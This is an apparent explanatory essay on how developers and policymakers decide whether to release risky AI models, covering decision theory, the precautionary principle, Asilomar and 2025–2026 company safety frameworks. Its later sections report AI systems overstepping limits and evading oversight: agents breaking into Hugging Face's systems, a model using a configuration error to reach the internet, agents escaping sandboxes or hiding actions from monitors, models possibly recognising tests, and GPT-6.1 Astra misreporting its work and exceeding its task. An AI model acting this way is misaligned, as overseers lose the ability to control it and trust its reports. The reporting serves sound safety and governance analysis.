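| Releasing a dangerous model now costs 100,000 | 0.01% and 67% | Hold back | Staged release |
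| Staged release of a harmless model costs 50 | 5.3% and 40% | Hold back | Staged release |
| Staged release of a dangerous model costs 500 | 2.0% and 12% | Hold back | Hold back |
| Holding back costs 400 | 1.1% and 100% | Staged release | Staged release |

If the catastrophe were a hundred times worse, more sceptics would accept staged release, but the choice between staged release and holding back would not change. The result depends much more on how well staging works. If staging gave no protection, nobody would want it, and the best choice would be to release the model below a 7% chance of danger and hold it back above that. Someone who put the chance at 2% would then no longer agree with someone who put it at 60%. A developer can get evidence on how well staging works by rehearsing how quickly it would notice misuse and withdraw the model.

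The last row could be the view of someone who expects the model to speed up medical research. They would prefer staged release to holding back even if the model were certainly dangerous, because the loss from staged release is at most 100. Others may consider 100 units of harm from an attack worse than 400 units of lost benefits. If someone assigns an infinite loss to human extinction, every option with any chance of extinction has an infinite expected loss, so expected loss can't rank those options.

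### What is a test worth?

The developer could also test the model before choosing. Suppose the model has a 5% chance of being dangerous. Without a test, staged release is best, with an expected loss of 10 + 90 × 0.05 = 14.5. A perfect test would let the developer release a harmless model at no loss and hold back a dangerous one at a loss of 70, so the expected loss would be 0.05 × 70 = 3.5. The test is therefore worth 14.5 − 3.5 = 11 units. If its expense and delay together come to more than 11 units, the developer should skip the test and use staged release.

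A real test is worth less. In the previous section's example, a harmless model always passes and a dangerous model fails nine times in ten. A pass lowers the chance of danger to about 0.5%, so the developer releases the model; if the model fails, the developer holds it back. The expected loss is 0.045 × 70 for the dangerous models the test catches plus 0.005 × 1,000 for those it misses, or 8.15, so the test is worth about 6.4 units. But if a dangerous model usually recognises the test and passes 91% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of danger only to 4.6%. The developer would then choose staged release, as it would without the test, so the test is worth only about 0.1 units.

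A perfect test is worth 10 + 20*p* units to anyone whose probability *p* lies between 1.1% and 67%, so everyone in that range should be willing to give up at least 10 units for it. To the sceptic at 0.1%, it is worth less than one unit. Sceptics who call extra testing a waste may therefore be reasoning correctly from their own estimate, and asking them what result would change their decision is more useful than accusing them of not caring about evidence.

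### Searching for the futures in which a plan fails

Real decisions involve many more unknowns than one probability and six losses. Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making for such cases, and *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios* set it out formally in 2006. Planners using this method start with a plan and look for the futures in which it fails, instead of following the usual approach of predicting the future and then choosing the best plan for it. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes four steps.

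1. The people involved list their goals, their options and what they are unsure about.
2. Analysts run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions each time.
3. They look for what the failures have in common.
4. Everyone compares the cost of fixing the plan with the protection gained, and they repeat the process with the improved plan.

In 2005, the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water agency in Southern California, wrote a long-range plan without considering climate change. RAND later tested the plan in 200 futures and counted it as failing if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate. The plan failed in nearly 120. The cause was a combination of three changes: at least 10% less rain and snow, at least 3% less of it seeping into underground reserves, and climate change affecting imported water more than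 expected. RAND then tested a version with the same early investments in which the agency checked every five years for a growing gap between supply and demand and responded to it. That version failed in about 30 futures. The agency chose a version with more recycling and storage, which failed in 25. According to Lempert and colleagues, even customers who doubted climate change supported it.

In their second case, an official forecast depended on a single assumption. In 2007 Congress was considering whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, which it later did. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury expected the guarantee to cost taxpayers money, because they assumed that without it Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied this assumption and 16 others, and found that the guarantee saved taxpayers money at almost any other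 level of compensation.

Both accounts come from the method's developers, and finding a plan's weaknesses on a computer doesn't prove that the revised plan will do better in practice. The method still suits the dispute over staged release. Suppose the model is dangerous, and people disagree about how much harm immediate release would do and how much of that harm staging would prevent. The table shows the loss from staged release in nine possible futures.

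| Harm from releasing now | Staging prevents 50% | Staging prevents 90% | Staging prevents 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 10 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 100 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

The group could count an option as failing in a future if its loss there is at least 50 units greater than the best option's. Releasing now fails in all nine futures. Staged release fails in the three where it loses 500 or more. Holding back, which still loses 70, fails in the three where staged release loses 10 or less, and it would also fail if the model were harmless. The group can then discuss whether more than about a hundred units of harm could occur despite staged release. These counts are not probabilities, since an analyst could change them by adding more futures of one kind.

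Nobody has a simulation of AI companies, attackers and governments comparable to the ones water engineers have for river basins. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* proposes a shared software model of the parts that interest many AI policy organisations, as the cheapest way to start. The model's forecasts would be poor, but Lempert and colleagues use models only to work out what follows from each set of assumptions.

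Institutions can also apply the idea without a computer. Xavier wants public bodies to write rules that remain usable whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates, because the OECD assigns no probabilities to its scenarios. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States focus on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, and on keeping its options open, instead of trying to win a race or slow one down. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) warns that searching for better predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a test had almost no value if its result would not change the decision.

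### The precautionary principle

Some people would hold a model back until someone shows that it is safe. They often appeal to the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong forms. Governments adopted a weak form in the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. In 1998, a group of scientists, lawyers and environmental campaigners issued a stronger form, the Wingspread Statement. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if cause and effect are not fully established, and puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead.

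The weak form rules out one bad argument for doing nothing and leaves all three options in the table open. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form forbids every option, because each one carries risks. Strict drug testing protects patients from side effects, but some people die waiting for the drug. Blocking nuclear power may mean burning more coal. Holding back an AI model might delay a medical treatment or let a less careful rival take the lead, so the strong form, applied consistently, would forbid both releasing the model and holding it back. Sunstein thinks people overlook this problem because they focus on the most vivid danger and forget the others. He does support extra caution when the worst outcome is catastrophic and nobody can estimate its probability.

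The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) that the principle makes sense within limits. Drawing on John Rawls, he argued that maximin is reasonable when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could face unacceptably bad outcomes under the other options. Gardiner added that the feared outcomes must be realistic. In the example, a loss of 1,000 may well be unacceptable, which counts against immediate release. But if people could live with a loss of 100, or care a great deal about the 60 units that a staged release would save if the model is harmless, these conditions give them no reason to hold the model back.

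Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), deals with Sunstein's objection more directly. An institution must first state how serious a harm must be, and how good the evidence for it, to justify a precaution, and then apply the same standard to the precaution itself. If a plausible danger of losing 500 units or more rules out an option, immediate release is ruled out, while staged release and holding back remain. Of the precautions that meet the standard, Steel would choose the one that sacrifices less, which here would usually be staged release.

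This avoids paralysis as long as at least one option passes. If someone has equally good evidence that the medical progress lost through delay would be worth 500 units, holding back fails too. The principle can't settle the resulting dispute over that evidence.

### Who has to prove what?

Many people in AI policy think the state should have to prove its case before it restricts anything. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes several of them. Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz would keep existing rules until people understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Bommasani et al. (2024) wrote that evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called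 for empirical evidence when he vetoed SB 1047, a state bill on the safety of large models.

There are good reasons to require a state to show that a model adds risk before restricting it. A novice can already find dangerous information in libraries and on the internet, so restricting a model that provides it may not prevent any harm. In the laboratory trial described earlier, people with AI were no more likely to complete the main tasks than people without it. Restrictions also impose costs immediately, and firms that adapt to them may later defend them to keep out smaller competitors. A state that never had to show added risk could restrict almost any new product.

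Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased towards doing nothing. Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Evidence also tends to look good until an accident occurs. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it broke up in 1986. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades demanding more proof, and Casper and colleagues point out that five authors of the 2024 article had industry ties it did not disclose. (A later note mentioned unlisted affiliations but didn't name them.)

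Those ties are a reason to check the article's argument but don't refute it. The history is also selective, since the warnings about tobacco and fossil fuels were right. To judge how often demanding more proof is a mistake, we would need to count the false alarms too.

Casper and colleagues draw a useful distinction between substantive and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do, for example by banning a kind of release. Process rules govern how they do it, for example by making them register a model, assess its risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules now, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine by February 2025, while the UK and the United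 States had each adopted one, a government AI institute.

Casper and colleagues think these measures would be a small burden compared with bans, and that leading developers have already promised some of them. They give more weight to the worry that the information could lead to heavier regulation or lawsuits. They answer that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded people, and that persuading people is the purpose of evidence. Lawyers sometimes advise companies not to write down dangers that could be used against them in court. Disclosure rules may correct this bad incentive, but the reports help only if somebody competent reads them.

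The two sides may be closer than their slogans suggest. A year after his veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which consists mostly of process rules, such as requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

The remaining dispute is about the burden of proof. Those who want evidence of marginal risk put it on the state, which must show that a model adds danger before restricting it. The strong precautionary principle puts it on the developer, who must show that the model is safe. Casper and colleagues divide it, so that the developer must produce information but the state must still justify a ban. Courts similarly distinguish the duty to produce evidence from the duty to persuade.

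The standard of proof can matter as much as who has to meet it. Suppose the state may intervene only if a model is more likely than not to be dangerous. A model with a 20% chance of danger would go out immediately, with an expected loss of 200, compared with 28 under staged release. Now suppose the developer must instead show that the chance is below one in 1,000, or hold the model back. A model with a 0.5% chance of danger would be held back at a loss of 70, compared with an expected loss of 5 if it were released immediately. If staged release were the default while the evidence remained inconclusive, the expected loss would be 28 for the first model and about 10 for the second, so neither would be very large.

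*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* adds a practical point.

This 2025 paper argues that policymakers need resources to act early and scale up their response, and rules that respond quickly to changing conditions. Staged release by default would need both, because someone has to decide when each stage ends.

### Agreeing on an action without agreeing on the reasons

The people whose estimates are 2% and 60% could both support staged release, each for their own reasons. Sunstein called this an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on what to do without having to agree on why. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) proposes such agreements for AI policy, where some researchers worry mainly about present harms and others about much more capable future systems. It recommends them when a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and a practical problem is urgent.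 One precedent it cites is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose supporters held very different philosophies.

The campaign against anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s is another example. Natural and social scientists maintained broad agreement on concrete policy goals, built relationships with officials and stayed in contact with Soviet colleagues. Stix and Maas credit the scientists with preparing the way for the 1972 treaty. For AI, they suggest joint work on disinformation, military uses and how researchers publish work that others could misuse. People might support stricter publication norms for different reasons, such as fear of fraud or of the open development of far more powerful systems.

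Stix and Maas also warn that these agreements can be brittle. Suppose the first stage of a release produces evidence that is ten times as likely if the model is harmless as if it is dangerous. The person who put the chance of danger at 2% now puts it at about 0.2% and wants a full release. The person who put it at 60% now puts it at about 13% and wants to continue with the stages. The same reassuring evidence has ended their agreement. They could have reduced this problem by deciding at the start what would end each stage.

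An early bargain can also end a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. Stix and Maas say the worst result is agreement on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which hides the dispute and commits nobody to anything. A certification scheme with named tests would at least show what each side had accepted.

### Recombinant DNA

Biologists faced a similar choice in the early 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some feared they might create a new infectious disease or spread cancer genes. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, including giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and inserting DNA from animal viruses into them. The pause was voluntary, and researchers generally observed it.

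About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what should follow the pause. They replaced it with precautions that increased with the suspected danger. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the lab, and scientists would continue to postpone the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned this approach into detailed guidelines in 1976.

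Scientists then tested these fears. Specialists in gut bacteria concluded in 1977 that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become capable of causing an epidemic. NIH researchers put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found that the DNA was much less infectious there than the virus itself. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions. In 2008 Berg wrote that researchers had carried out countless experiments without a reported incident.

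Stix and Maas count Asilomar as a success for cooperation because its open discussion encouraged informed public and political debate. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later regretted it and thought the restrictions had held up useful research. The research turned out to be harmless, but that doesn't show he was right. In the example with a 5% chance of danger, staged release is the best choice even though the model will turn out to be harmless 19 times out of 20. The biologists had also limited the delay to research by naming particular experiments and ending the general pause after seven months.

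The biologists at Asilomar, which people who want an AI pause often cite, had several advantages. Much of their field's work depended on public grants, so the NIH could enforce its guidelines by withholding money, whereas frontier AI companies depend on investors and customers. The feared experiments were also easy to list, while there is no agreed list of the training runs that might produce AGI. Still, Asilomar did little about deliberate misuse, which its organisers had left off the agenda. Nor could a voluntary pause restrain the secret biological weapons programme that the Soviet Union was expanding at the time.

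The biologists could also relax the rules safely because the bacteria they were studying hardly changed. A 1977 test on the standard strain of *E. coli* was still informative in 1982. But results from a frontier model may not apply to its successor a few months later, so a regulator who relaxed the rules after reassuring results would soon need new tests.

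## How have AI companies decided whether to train and release powerful models?

So far, companies that release frontier models in stages have mostly decided for themselves when each stage begins and ends. The leading companies decide under their own frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that link what a model can do to the safeguards it must have. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have had to apply these policies to models they could no longer show to be harmless, and both have changed their rules in that time.

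### Thresholds, safeguards and the people who decide

A company's safety framework starts with a list of dangers, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. For each, the company sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which it must strengthen its safeguards or stop. Staff test new models against the thresholds, and senior people decide whether the safeguards are good enough. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, found that all three also set conditions for halting development.

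OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it, because it could do harm from inside the company. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can break into well-defended systems through flaws their makers don't know about (zero-days), or give real help with complex, stealthy intrusions. It is Critical if it can find and exploit such flaws in many hardened, important systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal.

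| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research; loss of control |
| What follows from reaching one | Planned safeguards and a published analysis | Required safeguards before release or during development | A response plan |
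| Who recommends | Internal experts | Safety Advisory Group of senior staff | Internal staff |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership | One or more internal councils |

A committee of OpenAI's board oversees the leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. The policy gives the board and the trust a veto only if the decision depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose much of the same risk. According to *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025), Google DeepMind's response plans go to councils such as its AGI Safety Council or Google's Trust and Compliance Council. None of the three companies gives a government or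 an outside tester a veto.

The companies' policies also cover different dangers. Anthropic has no threshold for hacking, so a model could reach OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity without crossing any of Anthropic's thresholds. The companies address their legal duties in documents separate from these policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers European law and may define catastrophic risk differently from the company's own policy.

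### Acting on what tests cannot rule out

Test results are often too uncertain to show whether a model has crossed a threshold. A company could wait to add safeguards until it is confident that the model has crossed it, or add them as soon as it can't rule this out.

A company that acts when it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold can act months earlier than one that waits for proof. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350. Suppose both companies had set the threshold at 300 minutes, and the range stayed equally wide in proportion to the estimate. The top of the range would pass 300 when the estimate reached about 139 minutes, and the bottom would pass it when the estimate reached about 648. The first company would therefore act 2.2 doublings earlier than the second, or nine to 16 months earlier if task length doubles every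 four to seven months.

If a company adds safeguards before it has proof that a model is dangerous, some models will get safeguards they don't need, and these will get in the way of legitimate users. Better tests would reduce the uncertainty, so there would be fewer unnecessary safeguards and less delay. This gives the company a commercial reason to improve its tests, whereas a company that waits for proof can gain from keeping its tests vague.

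### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic used the cautious rule when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. In one of its trials, people who drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high with the model as with the internet alone. Anthropic had ruled out that its earlier models crossed its threshold for helping novices. It said it could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it did not conclude that the model had crossed the threshold.

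Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time allowed a release if the model was far enough from every threshold or if the company had put its third level of safeguards ("ASL-3") in place. Since October 2024, Anthropic had required positive evidence of that distance. Without that evidence, the company activated the ASL-3 safeguards, which included automatic filters against weapons questions and tighter security around the model's weights. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had authority over the final decision.

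Anthropic seems to have made this decision because of its rule, since no accident had forced it to act. But it could also change the rule. On 14 May, eight days before the release, it narrowed the security standard so that ASL-3 no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from many users getting past the filters, which has little to do with theft by a few employees. That is reasonable, but outsiders can't tell whether it would have changed the standard if it hadn't been about to release a model that might have to meet it.

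### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise in February 2026 in version 3.0 of its policy. Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep what had worked and be more open about its decisions. It now promises a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks.

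Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. It also found that fixed lists of safeguards were too rigid for abilities nobody had yet seen.

The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For AI that can automate research, it recommends that every leading developer show that no user or thief, even one backed by a powerful state, could use the model to make a catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet this standard alone. Its own plans include doing ambitious security research, keeping logs of all critical development work, and using AI to search those logs for signs of trouble.

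Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it would hold back until it could make a strong case for safety or no longer had a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic would match them before going ahead. The most likely situation may be a close race in which some companies are careful and others aren't, which neither promise covers. In that case the company promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

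The news site Transformer headlined its report on the change "The end of voluntary pauses". Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, told *Time* that he understood the change but worried that danger could now grow gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) objects to any clause that lets a company lower its safeguards because a rival has none, since this relaxes a commitment without reducing the harm.

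Anthropic itself writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", which means the company gave up its pledge to pause before keeping it had required any sacrifice. Such a pledge matters only under pressure, although an honest forecast of what the company would do then is more useful to governments than a promise it expected to break.

The remaining thresholds are also hard to define. Anthropic counts AI research as automated if its models could replace all of its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, doubling the pace would fit two years' progress into one, equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). In July 2026 the company added that the second test is not met if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, leaving the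 overall pace unchanged. The definition affects when Anthropic must get an external review. A review is compulsory if a Risk Report covers a model past this threshold and the public version leaves out important information. Otherwise, it is compulsory only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

### OpenAI's "High" ratings

OpenAI followed a similar path at first. In June 2025 it announced extra testing and safeguards as its models approached the High threshold in biology. The next month it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology and chemistry. It said this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

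In December 2025, before any model had reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* announced that the company would plan as though each new model could reach it. In February 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High, again as a precaution.

OpenAI released both models with additional safeguards, as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4. In all three cases, the cautious rule changed how the company released the model but didn't prevent the release. OpenAI's leadership made the decisions under the framework, and no incident had forced them. The ratings also did fairly little commercial harm, because the products could go on sale with filters that most customers would seldom notice.

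### GPT-6 Astra

The first Critical rating led OpenAI to restrict its own work on Astra, an unreleased model. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said that expert judgement and tests over the previous few days had led the company to conclude that it couldn't rule out Critical abilities in Astra. OpenAI paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor every use of it as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said this might be the first time a leading company had publicly slowed a model because of its hacking ability.

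By 1 September OpenAI had confirmed the rating, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because some of the answers might have been in its training data, OpenAI made another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In work led by experts, it also built an attack that took over a computer when a well-protected browser opened a single file.

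OpenAI then judged that its safeguards were sufficient. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would still get the model's help at least once about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). This is not the chance of a successful attack, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI has other defences, such as filters and account checks, but refusals alone would not be enough.

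OpenAI also tested whether Astra would break rules unprompted. It gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and left tempting routes into the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to use them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but Astra might have recognised the test, which OpenAI had modelled on a widely reported incident. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next*, a critical reading of OpenAI's documents, objects to drawing broad conclusions about a model's alignment from simulated everyday tasks.

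The release began on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got the model first and that paying ChatGPT customers would get it within days. OpenAI placed a more lasting restriction on the model's strongest hacking abilities, which it kept for a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

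OpenAI held back work 27 days before the release because its framework required safeguards during development. But the framework let OpenAI's leadership, who had a finished product ready to release, decide which safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI's two announcements don't name the people who decided or mention any disagreement among them.

### Pauses in training

OpenAI also stopped some of its training that summer, mainly because its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models the company intended to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer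 and restarted it on 28 August.

The incident had exposed a gap in OpenAI's monitoring, which concentrated on the work the company considered riskiest and did not cover every training run or test in which models could use tools. Afterwards the company required monitoring for all such runs and tests with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitoring system reports a probable breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the activity, so here too the company acts on a danger it can't rule out. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

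A second pause followed in September, when OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found unknown flaws, that OpenAI fixed them, and that training resumed on 1 October without internet access.

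Events prompted both pauses, although the possible Critical rating for Astra gave OpenAI another reason to delay restarting its largest run. Both pauses were short, and the company itself decided when the problem was solved. Later in October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, said that an earlier review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not checked this.

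### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*, the model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and handled complex jobs on its own, but in tests it was less honest about what it had done and sometimes went beyond its task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

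The problem was how the model behaved, so this bar was not one of the framework's capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* mentions an alignment test that models now have to pass before employees can use them, and the company seems to have applied a stricter standard of this kind to the release. OpenAI based its decision on test results rather than responding to an accident with this model. But it had not published the score a model needs, so nobody outside the company could have predicted the outcome or can tell whether it would decide the same way again.

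OpenAI's decision to pull Astra 6.1 was also easier than it may appear. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so OpenAI still had a leading product to sell, and customers don't want an assistant that misreports its work. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Sam Altman described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business. Mowshowitz welcomed both the decision and OpenAI's openness about it. OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further for later versions.

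A harder case would be a model that customers want, that is ahead of its rivals and that mainly endangers other people. The closest example is the delay to GPT-6 Astra, which lasted about four weeks.

### Safety cases before training

All these decisions came after a company had trained a capable model. On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI proposed an earlier check in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Developers would have to produce structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's first guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and how to investigate cases where a model misbehaves.

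This partly answers Feakins and colleagues, who complained that AI safety cases begin only when the model is finished. A document written before a run can still lead to changes in the run, such as removing internet access or adding a point at which staff must stop and test. It can't describe abilities the model doesn't have yet, so someone has to update it as training continues.

The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they may not become as rigorous for AI as for aviation. Mowshowitz thinks the practices would be a large improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out, but he isn't sure they would be enough.

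OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the company's current process. A model moves from research to internal use and then to outside customers, with a safety review before each step. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet know how the model will behave. As it gives the model more access, it relies more on the model's own alignment. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, with oversight by the board committee. The process doesn't require review by someone with no stake in the release, which would be a stronger safeguard.

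### Does it help if one company stops?

Anthropic's argument against pausing on its own depends on how its rivals would react. Suppose a careful company and a careless one are equally likely to build the first very dangerous system. The chance of a catastrophe is 1% if the careful company gets there first and 3% if the careless one does, so the overall chance is 2%. If the careful company stops and its rival carries on as before, the chance rises to 3%. But a rival that no longer fears losing might spend more time on safety. If this brought its risk below 2%, the pause would reduce the overall risk.

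Nobody knows which reaction is more likely. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are weak evidence, since they lasted only weeks and any effect on rivals would be hard to detect. A company that pauses can also publish what it found, which may lead others to look for the same fault. Another weakness of the argument is that every company can use it. If each believes it is the careful one, none will stop, and at least some of them must be wrong.

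Mengesha sees this as an ordinary public goods problem. A company that slows down bears the whole burden but shares the benefit with everyone. A company also gives up room to negotiate if it tells regulators and rivals exactly what would make it stop. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate change, in which a group had to contribute enough money to avoid a disaster. Cooperation collapsed when participants didn't know where the dangerous threshold was, even if they wanted to cooperate. AI companies are in a similar position because they disagree about which abilities are too dangerous and can't see how the others would respond.

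### A shared plan for failure

Company frameworks mostly cover prevention, through tests, safeguards and conditions for release. They contain little about how companies, cloud providers and governments would act together if prevention failed, which is the "coordination gap" in Mengesha's title. For example, if a model copied itself to computers outside its developer's control but could not improve itself further, it isn't obvious who should shut down which machines, or whether other companies should suspend similar models. Companies, cloud providers and governments might discuss these questions for the first time during the crisis.

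Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry to prepare for this.

1. An independent panel writes a set of scenarios, and a public authority keeps them.
2. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of power grids and similar systems, and government agencies each file a plan. It states what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.
3. The authority compares the plans, looking for gaps and conflicts.
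4. Participants rehearse the scenarios and revise their plans after drills and real incidents.

If the model escaped, a cloud provider might promise to suspend suspicious accounts within two hours of a warning. The developer's plan might give it a full day to confirm the escape before warning anyone. Each plan could look sensible alone, but comparing them would show that the developer's delay made the provider's speed of little use.

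The registry could keep detailed plans confidential. To discourage empty promises, it might require a company to deposit money that it would lose if it failed to act when its own conditions were met. Good plans might also earn the company access to public computing resources. Mengesha thinks openness about plans could greatly improve coordination even without legal commitments. Nobody has tested the registry with AI companies, and it would need staff who can recognize when a well-written plan is unrealistic. Nuclear safety and public health have comparable arrangements for reporting and classifying emergencies, but these took decades to develop. The registry would also do little to slow a race, since it mainly prepares people for the race's consequences.

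### Should the whole industry slow down?

If one company can't safely stop alone, companies could slow down together. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. According to the news agency ANI, he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators without waiting for others, which fits its new policy. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, but thezvi considers the terms weaker than that promise in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

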